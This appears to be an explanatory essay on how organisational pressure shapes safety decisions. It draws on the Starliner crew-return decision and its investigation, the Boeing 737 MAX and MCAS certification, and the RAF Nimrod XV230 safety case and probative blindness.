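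NASA had not shown that the thrusters would fail. Unlike on the night before Challenger's launch, the doubt counted against flying.

Nelson linked the decision to the two lost shuttles and said that NASA had asked employees for their objections. Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, was living on the space station when Columbia broke up, according to SpaceNews. These memories may have made NASA's leaders more cautious, but they had the same memories when they launched Starliner in June.

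A Crew Dragon took off that September with two astronauts instead of four, leaving seats for Wilmore and Williams. They returned to Earth in it on 18 March 2025, after 286 days in space on a mission planned to last 8 to 14 days.

Starliner landed safely without Wilmore and Williams in September 2024, but a thruster in the cabin section failed during the descent, leaving only one to control the capsule in that direction. The two astronauts would have survived the descent as it happened, but the investigators concluded that losing the remaining thruster would have killed a crew. The failed thruster belonged to a different set from those that had caused trouble in June, and the leading theory is that corrosion caused the failure.

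### The 2026 investigation

NASA chartered an independent investigation in February 2025 and published the results a year later. The team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, and made 61 recommendations. It described the summer of 2024 as much less orderly than NASA's officials had told the public at the time.

Interviewees remembered yelling in meetings. Spaceflight Now reported that one told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." The mission management team published no agendas, so people went to every meeting in case it settled how the crew would return. Technical staff also said they had too little time to study the data, which made the meetings unproductive. The investigators wrote that the technical authorities and other NASA offices felt undervalued or ignored (reproduced on Roberto's blog, 2026). It took "governance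 intervention" to get more analysis done before the final decision.

Some staff came to feel that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Forceful people in the programme and at Boeing presented the data so optimistically that some listeners took it for lobbying. Many also thought the programme's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone.

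Experience with the shuttle may have added to the problem. Several leading managers had worked in shuttle operations, and some interviewees thought these managers had carried over the assumption that the only choice was to accept the risk of coming home. This had often been true of the shuttle, which usually had no refuge in orbit and no other vehicle to collect its crew, but Wilmore and Williams could stay on the space station until another vehicle brought them home.

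The interviews took place after the mission had become an embarrassment, and people who had lost arguments had reason to remember them bitterly. NASA's statements in August 2024 were partly meant to reassure the public. The two accounts are still compatible. DeLoach and others could have worked hard to get dissent heard while many dissenters found the experience miserable. The need for an intervention suggests that the ordinary meetings were not getting dissent heard.

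The investigators identified three root causes, all organisational:

- In the programme's early years, NASA took a hands-off approach to the contract and did not learn enough about the capsule to judge whether to accept it.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate during the design phase, so the thrusters ended up operating outside the range for which they had been qualified.
- The Commercial Crew Program's culture favoured having two successful providers, which led it to accept more risk.

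The third cause is awkward because a second provider is also a safeguard, since Starliner could keep astronauts moving to and from the station if Crew Dragon were grounded. But that benefit would come later, and the two people making the test flight bore the risk. The policy of having two providers also gave the programme's managers a stake in Starliner's survival. Isaacman said that witnesses routinely believed those managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. NASA has acknowledged that the aim of having two providers influenced engineering and operational decisions, "especially during and immediately after the mission". Yet under the same policy NASA had funded Crew Dragon, which allowed it to decide in August against bringing the crew home on Starliner.

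Isaacman's harsher remarks about leadership concern decisions made under his predecessor, and he had flown twice as a private astronaut on Crew Dragon, Starliner's competitor. The findings do not depend on him, because the team finished its report the month before he took office.

On the day it released the report, NASA also reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category covers mishaps that involve direct costs of $2 million or more, the loss of a crewed craft, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight. Isaacman put the cost at about a hundred times the $2 million threshold. The category includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia, but also a recent wheels-up landing by a NASA research aircraft in which nobody was hurt.

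The classification had practical consequences because a Type A mishap requires an independent review. NASA took 21 months to declare the mishap. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, argued that declaring a mishap or a close call soon after docking would have made it much clearer who was to decide on the crew's return.

### Why August went differently

NASA's technical authorities date from the reforms after the Columbia accident, so they were already in place when Starliner launched with its crew in June. Their existence alone cannot explain why NASA decided in August not to bring the crew home on Starliner.

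Before the June launch, thrusters had failed only on uncrewed flights. By August, five had failed with people aboard, and weeks of tests had not produced a reliable forecast of how the thrusters would perform. This new evidence would have moved any fair-minded reviewer towards caution, but Boeing had much the same evidence and concluded that the crew could fly home on Starliner.

The consequences of refusing had changed at least as much. In June, stopping meant another delay to a programme that had been on the verge of launching for years, with no clear end to requalifying the thrusters. In August, it meant giving up two seats on the next Dragon, leaving two astronauts in orbit for another six months and embarrassing Boeing. NASA would still recover the capsule and its flight data, because Starliner could land itself. The decision was also easier because officials only had to judge whether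 Starliner was a worse risk than a capsule that had been carrying crews for four years, rather than whether it was safe enough in itself.

NASA and Boeing also had more time to argue than Thiokol's engineers, who had a single evening in 1986. The astronauts were safe on the station, and the main deadline was freeing a docking port before the next Dragon arrived in late September.

Procedure still made a difference. When the control board could not agree, the question went to the agency's leaders, and the intervention the investigators described led to analysis the programme might otherwise have skipped. If the programme's managers had held the nearly unilateral power that DeLoach attributed to their shuttle predecessors, they might have decided earlier and in Boeing's favour. This is a guess, since the programme did eventually recommend returning the capsule without its crew.

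Circumstances probably mattered more. Under the formal process, NASA accepted the thrusters when stopping was difficult and rejected them when stopping had become fairly easy. Without a second capsule, NASA would have had to weigh the same uncertainty against leaving two people in orbit with no arranged way home, and it could well have decided to risk the flight. Two decisions are too few to separate the effect of the new evidence from the effect of having another capsule. The process did lead in August to a decision that Boeing opposed and many in the programme had resisted, but under conditions that few organisations can count on.

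### Boeing's response and the next flights

Boeing thanked NASA for the investigation and said it had made "substantial progress" on technical corrections and "driven significant cultural changes across the team". It also restated its commitment to having two providers.

NASA's inspector general, who audits the agency from within, published a separate review on 30 June 2026, *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. It traces part of the trouble to overconfidence in Boeing, which had long experience of spaceflight and was using components that had flown before. As a result, NASA accepted the company's unrealistic schedules. NASA also did not use its limited contractual right to Boeing's data from flight-simulator training, so it never fully analysed failures that had occurred in that training. The auditors questioned $127.9 million in payments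 to Boeing because they found that NASA had authorised further flights too early.

NASA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, according to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026). One was to delay payments until Starliner is certified to carry people. This protects NASA from paying for flights that never happen, but it also gives Boeing another financial reason to want certification quickly.

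According to The Space Review, NASA announced in November 2025 that the next Starliner would carry only cargo. In September 2026, NASA said that this flight would launch in December or January. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives the scheduled date as January 2027. *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (Spaceflight Now, 2026) reports that astronauts would follow in mid-2028. *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the upgrades and the certification of a new rocket will cost NASA another $359 million.

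The cargo flight will test changes meant to keep the service module cooler. NASA and Boeing will not finish redesigning the module's thruster valves until after that flight, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). Unless they add another uncrewed flight, the new valves will first reach orbit with astronauts aboard, so NASA will have to rely heavily on ground qualification, which it failed to resolve before 2024.

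Isaacman has promised that no crew will fly until engineers understand and correct the causes, the propulsion system is fully qualified, and NASA has carried out the appropriate recommendations. He also says he does not want to keep setting launch dates that the programme cannot meet. But the old incentives remain. NASA still wants a second provider, and more urgently now that SpaceX intends to retire Crew Dragon. NASA also plans to stop using the station in 2030, so every delay leaves Starliner fewer missions there.

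The rocket may also cause delays. Starliner flies on the Atlas V, which is due to retire, and NASA wants to certify the newer Vulcan to replace it. A Vulcan failed to reach orbit on 15 November 2026, and The Vanguard USA's *ULA Blames Low Booster Performance for Vulcan Failure* (2026) reports problems on three of Vulcan's five flights.

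## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer

NASA was Boeing's customer for Starliner and could refuse to fly its crew home in it. With airliners, Boeing's own employees do much of the safety review on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA approved the 737 MAX, the latest version of a 1967 design, in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing another 157. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

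Much of the public evidence on how MCAS passed its reviews comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report after 18 months of work. The committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's most useful evidence is a large set of internal emails, test records and slides, which readers can judge separately from the committee's conclusions.

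### Who checks an airliner

The FAA does not have enough staff to review every new Boeing design in full, Stars and Stripes (2021) reported. Under Organization Designation Authorization, it lets a manufacturer run a unit of employees who check designs against federal rules and make findings on the agency's behalf. These authorised representatives must act for the FAA in this work, but they remain Boeing employees. Some had to help develop a technical proposal and then approve it.

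The FAA decides which findings to delegate and can revise that decision during a project. By November 2016, four months before it certified the MAX, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

How much checking a system gets depends largely on how bad its failure would be. Unlike in the Department of Defense matrix, the severity grade in airliner certification determines how unlikely the designer must make the failure. A "major" failure, which significantly cuts safety margins or adds to the pilots' workload, may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", by convention no more than once in a billion hours, and no single fault may be able to cause it. The designer therefore has to add a second sensor or some other backup if a failure is graded catastrophic, but usually not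 if it is graded major, which also requires less analysis.

Engineers cannot grade a failure without assuming something about the pilots. In May 2014, for example, a Boeing employee wrote in a meeting summary that MCAS ceasing to work would be a minor failure if a light warned the pilots and a major one if nothing did.

### MCAS and the ten-second test

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It responded to a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. In Boeing's first design, MCAS could act only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely make, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

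The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major". Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and to correct it or cut power to the stabiliser's motor. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of failure within four seconds.

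Boeing had evidence that some pilots might take longer than four seconds to respond. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. The House committee found this test mentioned in six versions of an internal requirements document, written between 2015 and 2018. These versions gave about four seconds as the typical reaction time and warned that a reaction slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic. At least four authorised representatives knew of the test. The committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA about it, and Boeing replied that no rule required it to.

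The typical reaction time is the wrong figure to rely on if everyone aboard dies whenever the pilots are slow, even though one slow response does not show that most pilots are slow. Suppose MCAS misfires once in 100,000 hours, the rate permitted for a failure graded "major", and one crew in a hundred reacts too late. That would cause one crash every 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

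In March 2016 two managers of the MAX programme approved a redesign of MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall. MCAS could now act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before. Boeing decided this did not require a new failure analysis, and its hazard table still listed the old limit. One of the two managers, chief project engineer Michael Teal, told the committee he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to react. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised.

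The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether this left it vulnerable to a single failure. In June 2016 a representative asked what would happen if the reading was wrong, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was untrue. That month MCAS kept working against a pilot during a test flight. When an engineer asked whether this was a safety problem, a colleague thought not, but noted that a pilot countering the system could gradually end up badly out of trim, which later happened to both crews. Boeing's staff had asked the right questions two years before the first crash, but dropped them after mistaken or casual replies.

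Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for its KC-46 military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could also override it by pulling back on the stick.

The MAX's version of MCAS, which used one sensor and had more power, was acceptable only on the assumption that the crew could always correct an unwanted activation in time. Without that assumption, a single faulty sensor could cause a catastrophe, and the certification rules would have required a different design.

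After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reviewed its own work and gave the FAA the results in December 2018. Its engineers had identified false sensor data as a possible fault but left it out of their failure analysis, citing "engineering judgment". They had treated repeated MCAS activations as no worse than one, and had never tested in a simulator how pilots would cope with the combination of failures that could trigger MCAS. Boeing concluded that none of this broke the FAA's rules, and a draft FAA review in early 2019 agreed. The hazard grade that went into the analysis was skewed too low.

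### The value of avoiding simulator training

Boeing was competing with Airbus, whose A320neo, like the MAX, was a more efficient version of an existing aircraft. One of the MAX's selling points was that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it after a short computer course. Boeing marketed it as a "no simulator required" aircraft in 2014, as Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, the Democrats who led the House investigation, pointed out in a letter to colleagues. The FAA did not even provisionally approve this level of training until August 2016.

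Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

Teal told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective", and this objective affected equipment decisions. In 2013 managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator that Boeing had used on its 787, partly because of the cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing later gave an award to the technical pilots who developed the computer course. In March 2017 its chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that the company would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require a simulator. Prosecutors later charged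 him with fraud over what he had told the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

MCAS put the promise at risk because the FAA might consider it something new that pilots had to practise. Boeing employees met in 2013 to discuss this. According to their minutes, emphasising that MCAS was new could mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which was already on the 737. An authorised representative approved the plan.

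Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had never hidden MCAS. Its staff had repeatedly mentioned the system by name to regulators and customers and described it as new. The committee accepted that the FAA had known of MCAS and that it was technically part of speed trim, but objected to how Boeing had presented it. An international team of aviation regulators found in 2019 that separate groups at the FAA received the information in fragments, which made the system's importance hard to see. The FAA wrote 88 papers on particular features of the MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS.

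These gaps affected the pilots' manual. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave the system out of the manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did. Most airline crews had never heard of MCAS, although they were the only protection if it misfired.

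In April 2015 the FAA reserved for itself the approval of a safety analysis that covered MCAS, but in December 2016 it delegated that approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a second safety analysis because of errors and left Boeing to approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

Boeing therefore had a strong reason to keep the assumption about pilots. If its engineers had concluded that ordinary pilots needed practice to stop MCAS in time, the company would have had to redesign the system or give up the sales promise. This incentive does not prove that anyone lowered the hazard grade for money. The four-second figure came from the regulator, and many engineers would have used it without thinking about Southwest. The committee said it was hard to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had shown poor judgement. The incentive more clearly explains why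 nobody reopened the assumption when the ten-second result appeared or when MCAS became four times as powerful.

### What Boeing's delegated staff reported

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 people took part. Of those who answered, 39 per cent said they had perceived "potential undue pressure", and four-fifths of this group had experienced it more than once. Among all respondents, 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

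"Potential undue pressure" could mean a manager demanding a signature or too much work, and respondents mentioned workload, schedules and the strain of serving both Boeing and the FAA. The survey covered all of Boeing's commercial aircraft, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted on a pilots' forum as *From WSJ*. The survey is good evidence that pressure on delegated staff was common, but it does not show that pressure changed the hazard grade for MCAS.

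According to the same report, more than 80 per cent of respondents were confident that Boeing had procedures for dealing with excessive pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97 per cent understood how to report it. But employees who know how to report pressure can still expect to suffer for doing so. Muilenburg said competitive pressure never took priority over safety, and his chief engineer said Boeing trained managers in how to treat the representatives.

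FAA employees had similar doubts about their own agency. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 49 per cent of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 43 per cent thought the FAA delegated too much to industry. Managers had also sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists, for example over lightning protection on the 787. Stephen Dickson, the FAA's administrator, called it "completely unacceptable" that some employees doubted that the agency took their concerns seriously, according to *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers*. He promised a programme to encourage them to report problems.

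### Why the MAX kept flying

Investigators suspected MCAS almost immediately after the Lion Air crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots what to do about a runaway stabiliser. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. The agency had also decided that Boeing must change the design, and expected a fix by July 2019.

In December, FAA analysts estimated that if MCAS was left as it was, the MAX could have more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's expected 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, even with the emergency order in force. The FAA still let the plane fly, which the House committee called gambling with the public's safety.

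On the FAA's own numbers, the decision looks less reckless than the forecast of 15 crashes over 30 years suggests. The forecast was for a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, which works out at one crash for every 9,600 aircraft-years if the fleet was always that size. In March 2019 airlines had only 387. A fleet of 387 would have flown about 230 aircraft-years in the seven months from the estimate to the planned fix, which gives roughly a 1 in 40 chance of another crash. If the forecast fleet averaged only half of 4,800 over the 30 years, the chance rises to about 1 in 20. Many people would still find that risk unacceptable for an airliner.

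Like the original certification, the estimate depended on crews responding correctly to an unwanted activation. The FAA assumed that only one crew in a hundred would fail to do so. By then MCAS had misfired on two Lion Air flights. On the first, an off-duty pilot in the spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew how to stop it. The second, the next day, crashed and killed everyone on board. Two cases are too few to measure a failure rate, and the emergency order should have made correct responses more likely. But if half of crews failed, the same calculation would predict more than one crash before July.

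The House committee could not find out which senior FAA officials had seen the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with its details. He defended the decision to wait for the fix by saying that pilots are "part of the system". Dickson, who took over the agency after both crashes, told Congress that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash at the time. He later confirmed in writing that the FAA had known that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS.

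The burden of proof had also moved from Boeing to its critics. Once the 737 MAX was in service, the FAA repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft. In February 2019, FAA officials told DeFazio and Larsen that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes. In January 2019 it proposed that pilots need only read about MCAS, the lowest level of training. On 1 March the FAA warned that this might not be enough. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed nine days later. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March, and the aircraft did not carry passengers in the United States again until December 2020.

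### The law, the expert panel and the door plug

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a command from the pilot. This requirement addresses Boeing's argument that it had no duty to share the ten-second test. The law also gave the FAA a say over which employees may serve as delegates and created penalties for managers who interfere with them.

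Progress was uneven. In August 2021 the FAA again raised concerns about the independence of Boeing's delegated staff, and Boeing replied that it was continuously working to protect that independence. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* describes an internal survey in which 49 per cent of the delegated engineers thought interference by managers had eased, 45 per cent saw no change and 6 per cent thought it had got worse. Boeing emphasised the improvement since 2019, when 44 per cent had reported undue pressure.

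Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024) explains that the law also ordered an outside review of companies that certify their own large airliners. The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, examined seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. Its report, which the FAA published in February 2024, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

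Boeing had by then introduced a safety management system, a set of written procedures for reporting and assessing hazards and tracking managers' responses. The panel found that the procedures followed international and FAA frameworks but many employees did not understand their role in them. Koenig (2024) reported that constant changes to training and procedures had left staff confused. The panel also found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. It did not find "objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched Boeing's descriptions, according to NTD's *FAA Expert Panel Finds Boeing Safety Culture ‘Inadequate and Confusing’*.

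The panel did find one improvement, a reorganisation of the management of Boeing's delegated unit that left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still punish people through their salaries and furlough rankings, according to a summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). The reform had moved the delegated staff further from the programme's managers, but inspectors still depended for their pay on the company they inspected.

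On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug, which fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets, and closed it without putting the bolts back. Boeing required staff to record the removal of any part so that an inspector would check the refitting, but nobody recorded this removal.

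In its final findings in June 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not giving its factory staff enough training, guidance and oversight to follow this procedure reliably. It also criticised the FAA, whose audits had not made Boeing correct repeated failures of this kind. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the two years before the accident and had not identified the risk. The panel had found employees who did not understand the company's written system, which can lead to failures like the missing record.

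In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the Renton factory, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and a disrupted schedule were endangering quality, and recommended stopping the line. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop in such conditions, he was told that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Nobody has shown that factory defects contributed to the 2018 and 2019 crashes, but his warning resembles what Boeing's workers said later. In a company survey of about 2,100 workers in May 2024, fewer than half of the frontline manufacturing staff said that schedule pressure had not caused their team to lower its standards, according to Gulf News' *May survey results were released in a memo ahead of a hearing*.

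The FAA acted more forcefully after the door-plug accident than it had after Lion Air. It grounded the affected aircraft within a day and limited Boeing to 38 new MAXs a month until October 2025, when it raised the limit to 42. These measures cost Boeing a great deal of revenue, so they are a clear case of a regulator resisting production pressure. But the FAA took them after a frightening and highly public failure, when doing nothing would have been harder to defend than limiting production.

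### Delegation in 2026

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and said in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it was tracking the completion of each one. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years, so the company's employees can keep making findings for the government until 2028.

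The FAA has been slower to return a narrower power, the right to certify that each finished aircraft is safe to fly. It took this right from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff alternating weeks. Both groups check aircraft from the same factories, so a lasting difference in the number of defects they report would suggest that who employs the inspectors still affects what they report.

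## The RAF Nimrod safety case

In 2001 the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) asked the manufacturer BAE Systems to assess the safety of the Nimrod, an aircraft the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. BAE and the ministry's own project team finished the work in 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The assessment had listed the hazard that caused the fire, and the project team had graded it "tolerable".

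The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to find out why the Nimrod was lost. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he traced the causes through more than 30 years of design, maintenance and management.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

BAE and the project team produced a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) cites a standard definition that requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensive and valid" for a given application in a given environment. A safety case for an aircraft patrolling the North Atlantic may therefore not cover the same aircraft refuelling in mid-air over a desert.

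Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) explain in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* that engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. The main claim, for example that an aircraft is acceptably safe to fly, is at the top. Narrower claims sit below it, such as that leaking fuel cannot catch fire in a particular bay. An engineer could support this claim by arguing that fuel never reaches anything hot there, and offer leak records and an inspection of the pipe insulation as evidence. If the records show regular leaks, the narrow claim fails, and so does the main claim unless something else, such as an extinguisher, controls the fire.

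A good safety case also includes the conditions that would defeat it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which includes "rebuttals" (circumstances in which a claim might be false) and "qualifiers" (how probable the claim is). Hobbs and his co-authors go further and attach a level of confidence to each part of the tree, so engineers can calculate where better evidence would help most.

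British regulators have used safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways, and some AI developers have adopted the idea. Guidance from the Ministry of Defence (MOD) gives practical reasons for writing one. Military staff change jobs often, so a written record preserves the reasons for a decision after the people who made it have left, and courts give written evidence more weight than spoken testimony. The method leaves the author free to choose the argument. This suits unusual machines, but it also allows someone who already believes the machine is safe to choose only evidence that supports that belief.

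### The hazard in the dry bay

A hot-air pipe ran through a bay beside one of the Nimrod's fuel tanks. The original manufacturer fitted the first section in about 1969, and British Aerospace, which later became BAE Systems, extended the hot-air system in about 1979. Around 1989 British Aerospace also added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. After these changes, fuel that overflowed during refuelling could run into the bay and touch metal at about 400 degrees. The bay had no fire suppression system, and the crew could not reach it.

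XV230's crew received a fire warning within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling, and the aircraft exploded about six minutes later. An RAF board of inquiry had little wreckage to examine, but concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on the hot pipe. Haddon-Cave agreed, and thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling.

A safety case should have caught this. Military regulations made safety cases compulsory in September 2002, when BAE was already working on the Nimrod's. BAE did the first two phases and the ministry's project team did the third, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the review's executive summary, which a training company has republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

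BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had yet shown they were under control, and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire hazard, H73, was in both categories. For many of the open hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work. According to Haddon-Cave, at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave its customer the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone.

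The gaps were visible in BAE's reports, but the project team did not read the reports carefully. It had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task and departed from its own safety management plan. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. An adviser in that position could have refused to sign, much as NASA's technical authorities can refuse to concur, but QinetiQ had never clarified its role.

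The project team then graded the hazards that BAE had left open. It rated H73 "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave said it plainly was not. The team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that the likelihood of an explosion in the bay was graded "improbable", Army Technology reported. Every later decision to keep the Nimrods flying relied on this skewed input, a grade with no sound analysis behind it.

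### Time, money and the belief that the Nimrod was safe

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the manufacturer took four years to prepare the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The work was still rushed at the end, which suggests bad planning more than an impossible deadline. Officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss in Scotland had no part in preparing it, and very few of them knew it existed.

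Buying a safety case in this way creates its own incentives. Haddon-Cave said that consultants often padded military safety cases of the period to justify their invoices and give the reports a "thud factor". The safety cases also tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. BAE was assessing modifications that its own predecessor had made, and neither the company nor the RAF would have welcomed a finding that they were dangerous.

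Budget cuts at the ministry added a different kind of pressure. In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes how a defence review in 1998 forced the organisation that supported military equipment to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. Meanwhile the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits and removed a tier of senior officers who had overseen project teams like Baber's. Baber told the Nimrod Review that he had at times felt "abandoned".

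In July 1998, RAF inspectors reviewing the Nimrod fleet warned that falling resources and growing demands threatened safe standards. Officials dismissed their concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then increased demands on the fleet. Its replacement, a rebuilt version called the MRA4, was running late. Haddon-Cave thought XV230 would probably have been out of service by September 2006 if the new aircraft had arrived on time.

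He considered the cuts a significant cause of the accident because they distracted managers from safety and left fewer people to check their work. He did not find that anyone graded H73 as tolerable to save money. The pressure mostly affected how closely people checked the safety work, whereas Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions protected a particular sales promise.

The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" better explains the quality of the work. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, and the people preparing the case saw their job as documenting what they already knew. To someone who already assumes an aircraft is safe, an open hazard looks like unfinished paperwork, and the natural response is to complete it.

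Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but it supports a weaker conclusion than they drew. Suppose a fleet flies 300,000 hours without a certain kind of fire. If such fires happened on average once in 100,000 hours, the fleet would have only about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one for that long, so the rate is probably lower. But if they happened once in 300,000 hours, the chance would be about 37 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the aircraft stays the same. The Nimrod's first 20 years provided no evidence about a refuelling system fitted around 1989, or about how pipes and seals would behave as they aged.

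In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the safety case still rated hazard H73 as tolerable.

The coroner said the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave rejected this and blamed structure, culture and procedure. But he also found that BAE had hidden unfinished work from its customer, which a shared mistaken belief cannot fully explain. Even so, the project team or QinetiQ could have discovered the concealment at several points if either had expected to find anything wrong.

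### Activities that cannot reveal danger

Rae and Alexander (2017) call this problem "probative blindness" in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*. An activity is probatively blind if it makes people more confident of safety than its results justify. The paper distinguishes assessment, which is finding out how safe something is, from assurance, which is demonstrating safety to others. Regulators tend to assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger, but often it would not have.

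A hypothetical example shows how inspecting an aircraft differs from auditing its paperwork. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a bay on the aircraft is dangerous. An inspector who looks inside passes 95 per cent of safe bays but only 20 per cent of dangerous ones. The chance that this bay is dangerous falls to about 2 per cent if she passes it and rises to 64 per cent if she fails it. Suppose instead that an auditor checks only whether the hazard form is complete, and passes 95 per cent of bays whether they are safe or dangerous. The chance stays at 10 per cent whatever he finds, so managers would be mistaken to feel reassured by his verdict, even if he has done his job perfectly.

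Rae and Alexander found a close match in Boeing's 787, which had two serious battery failures in January 2013. The battery's manufacturer had scanned every unit for stray debris and wrinkles in the cells, and rejected fewer than 1 per cent. Investigators later discovered that the scanners' resolution was too coarse to show either defect, and they found many such defects when they took apart batteries already in service.

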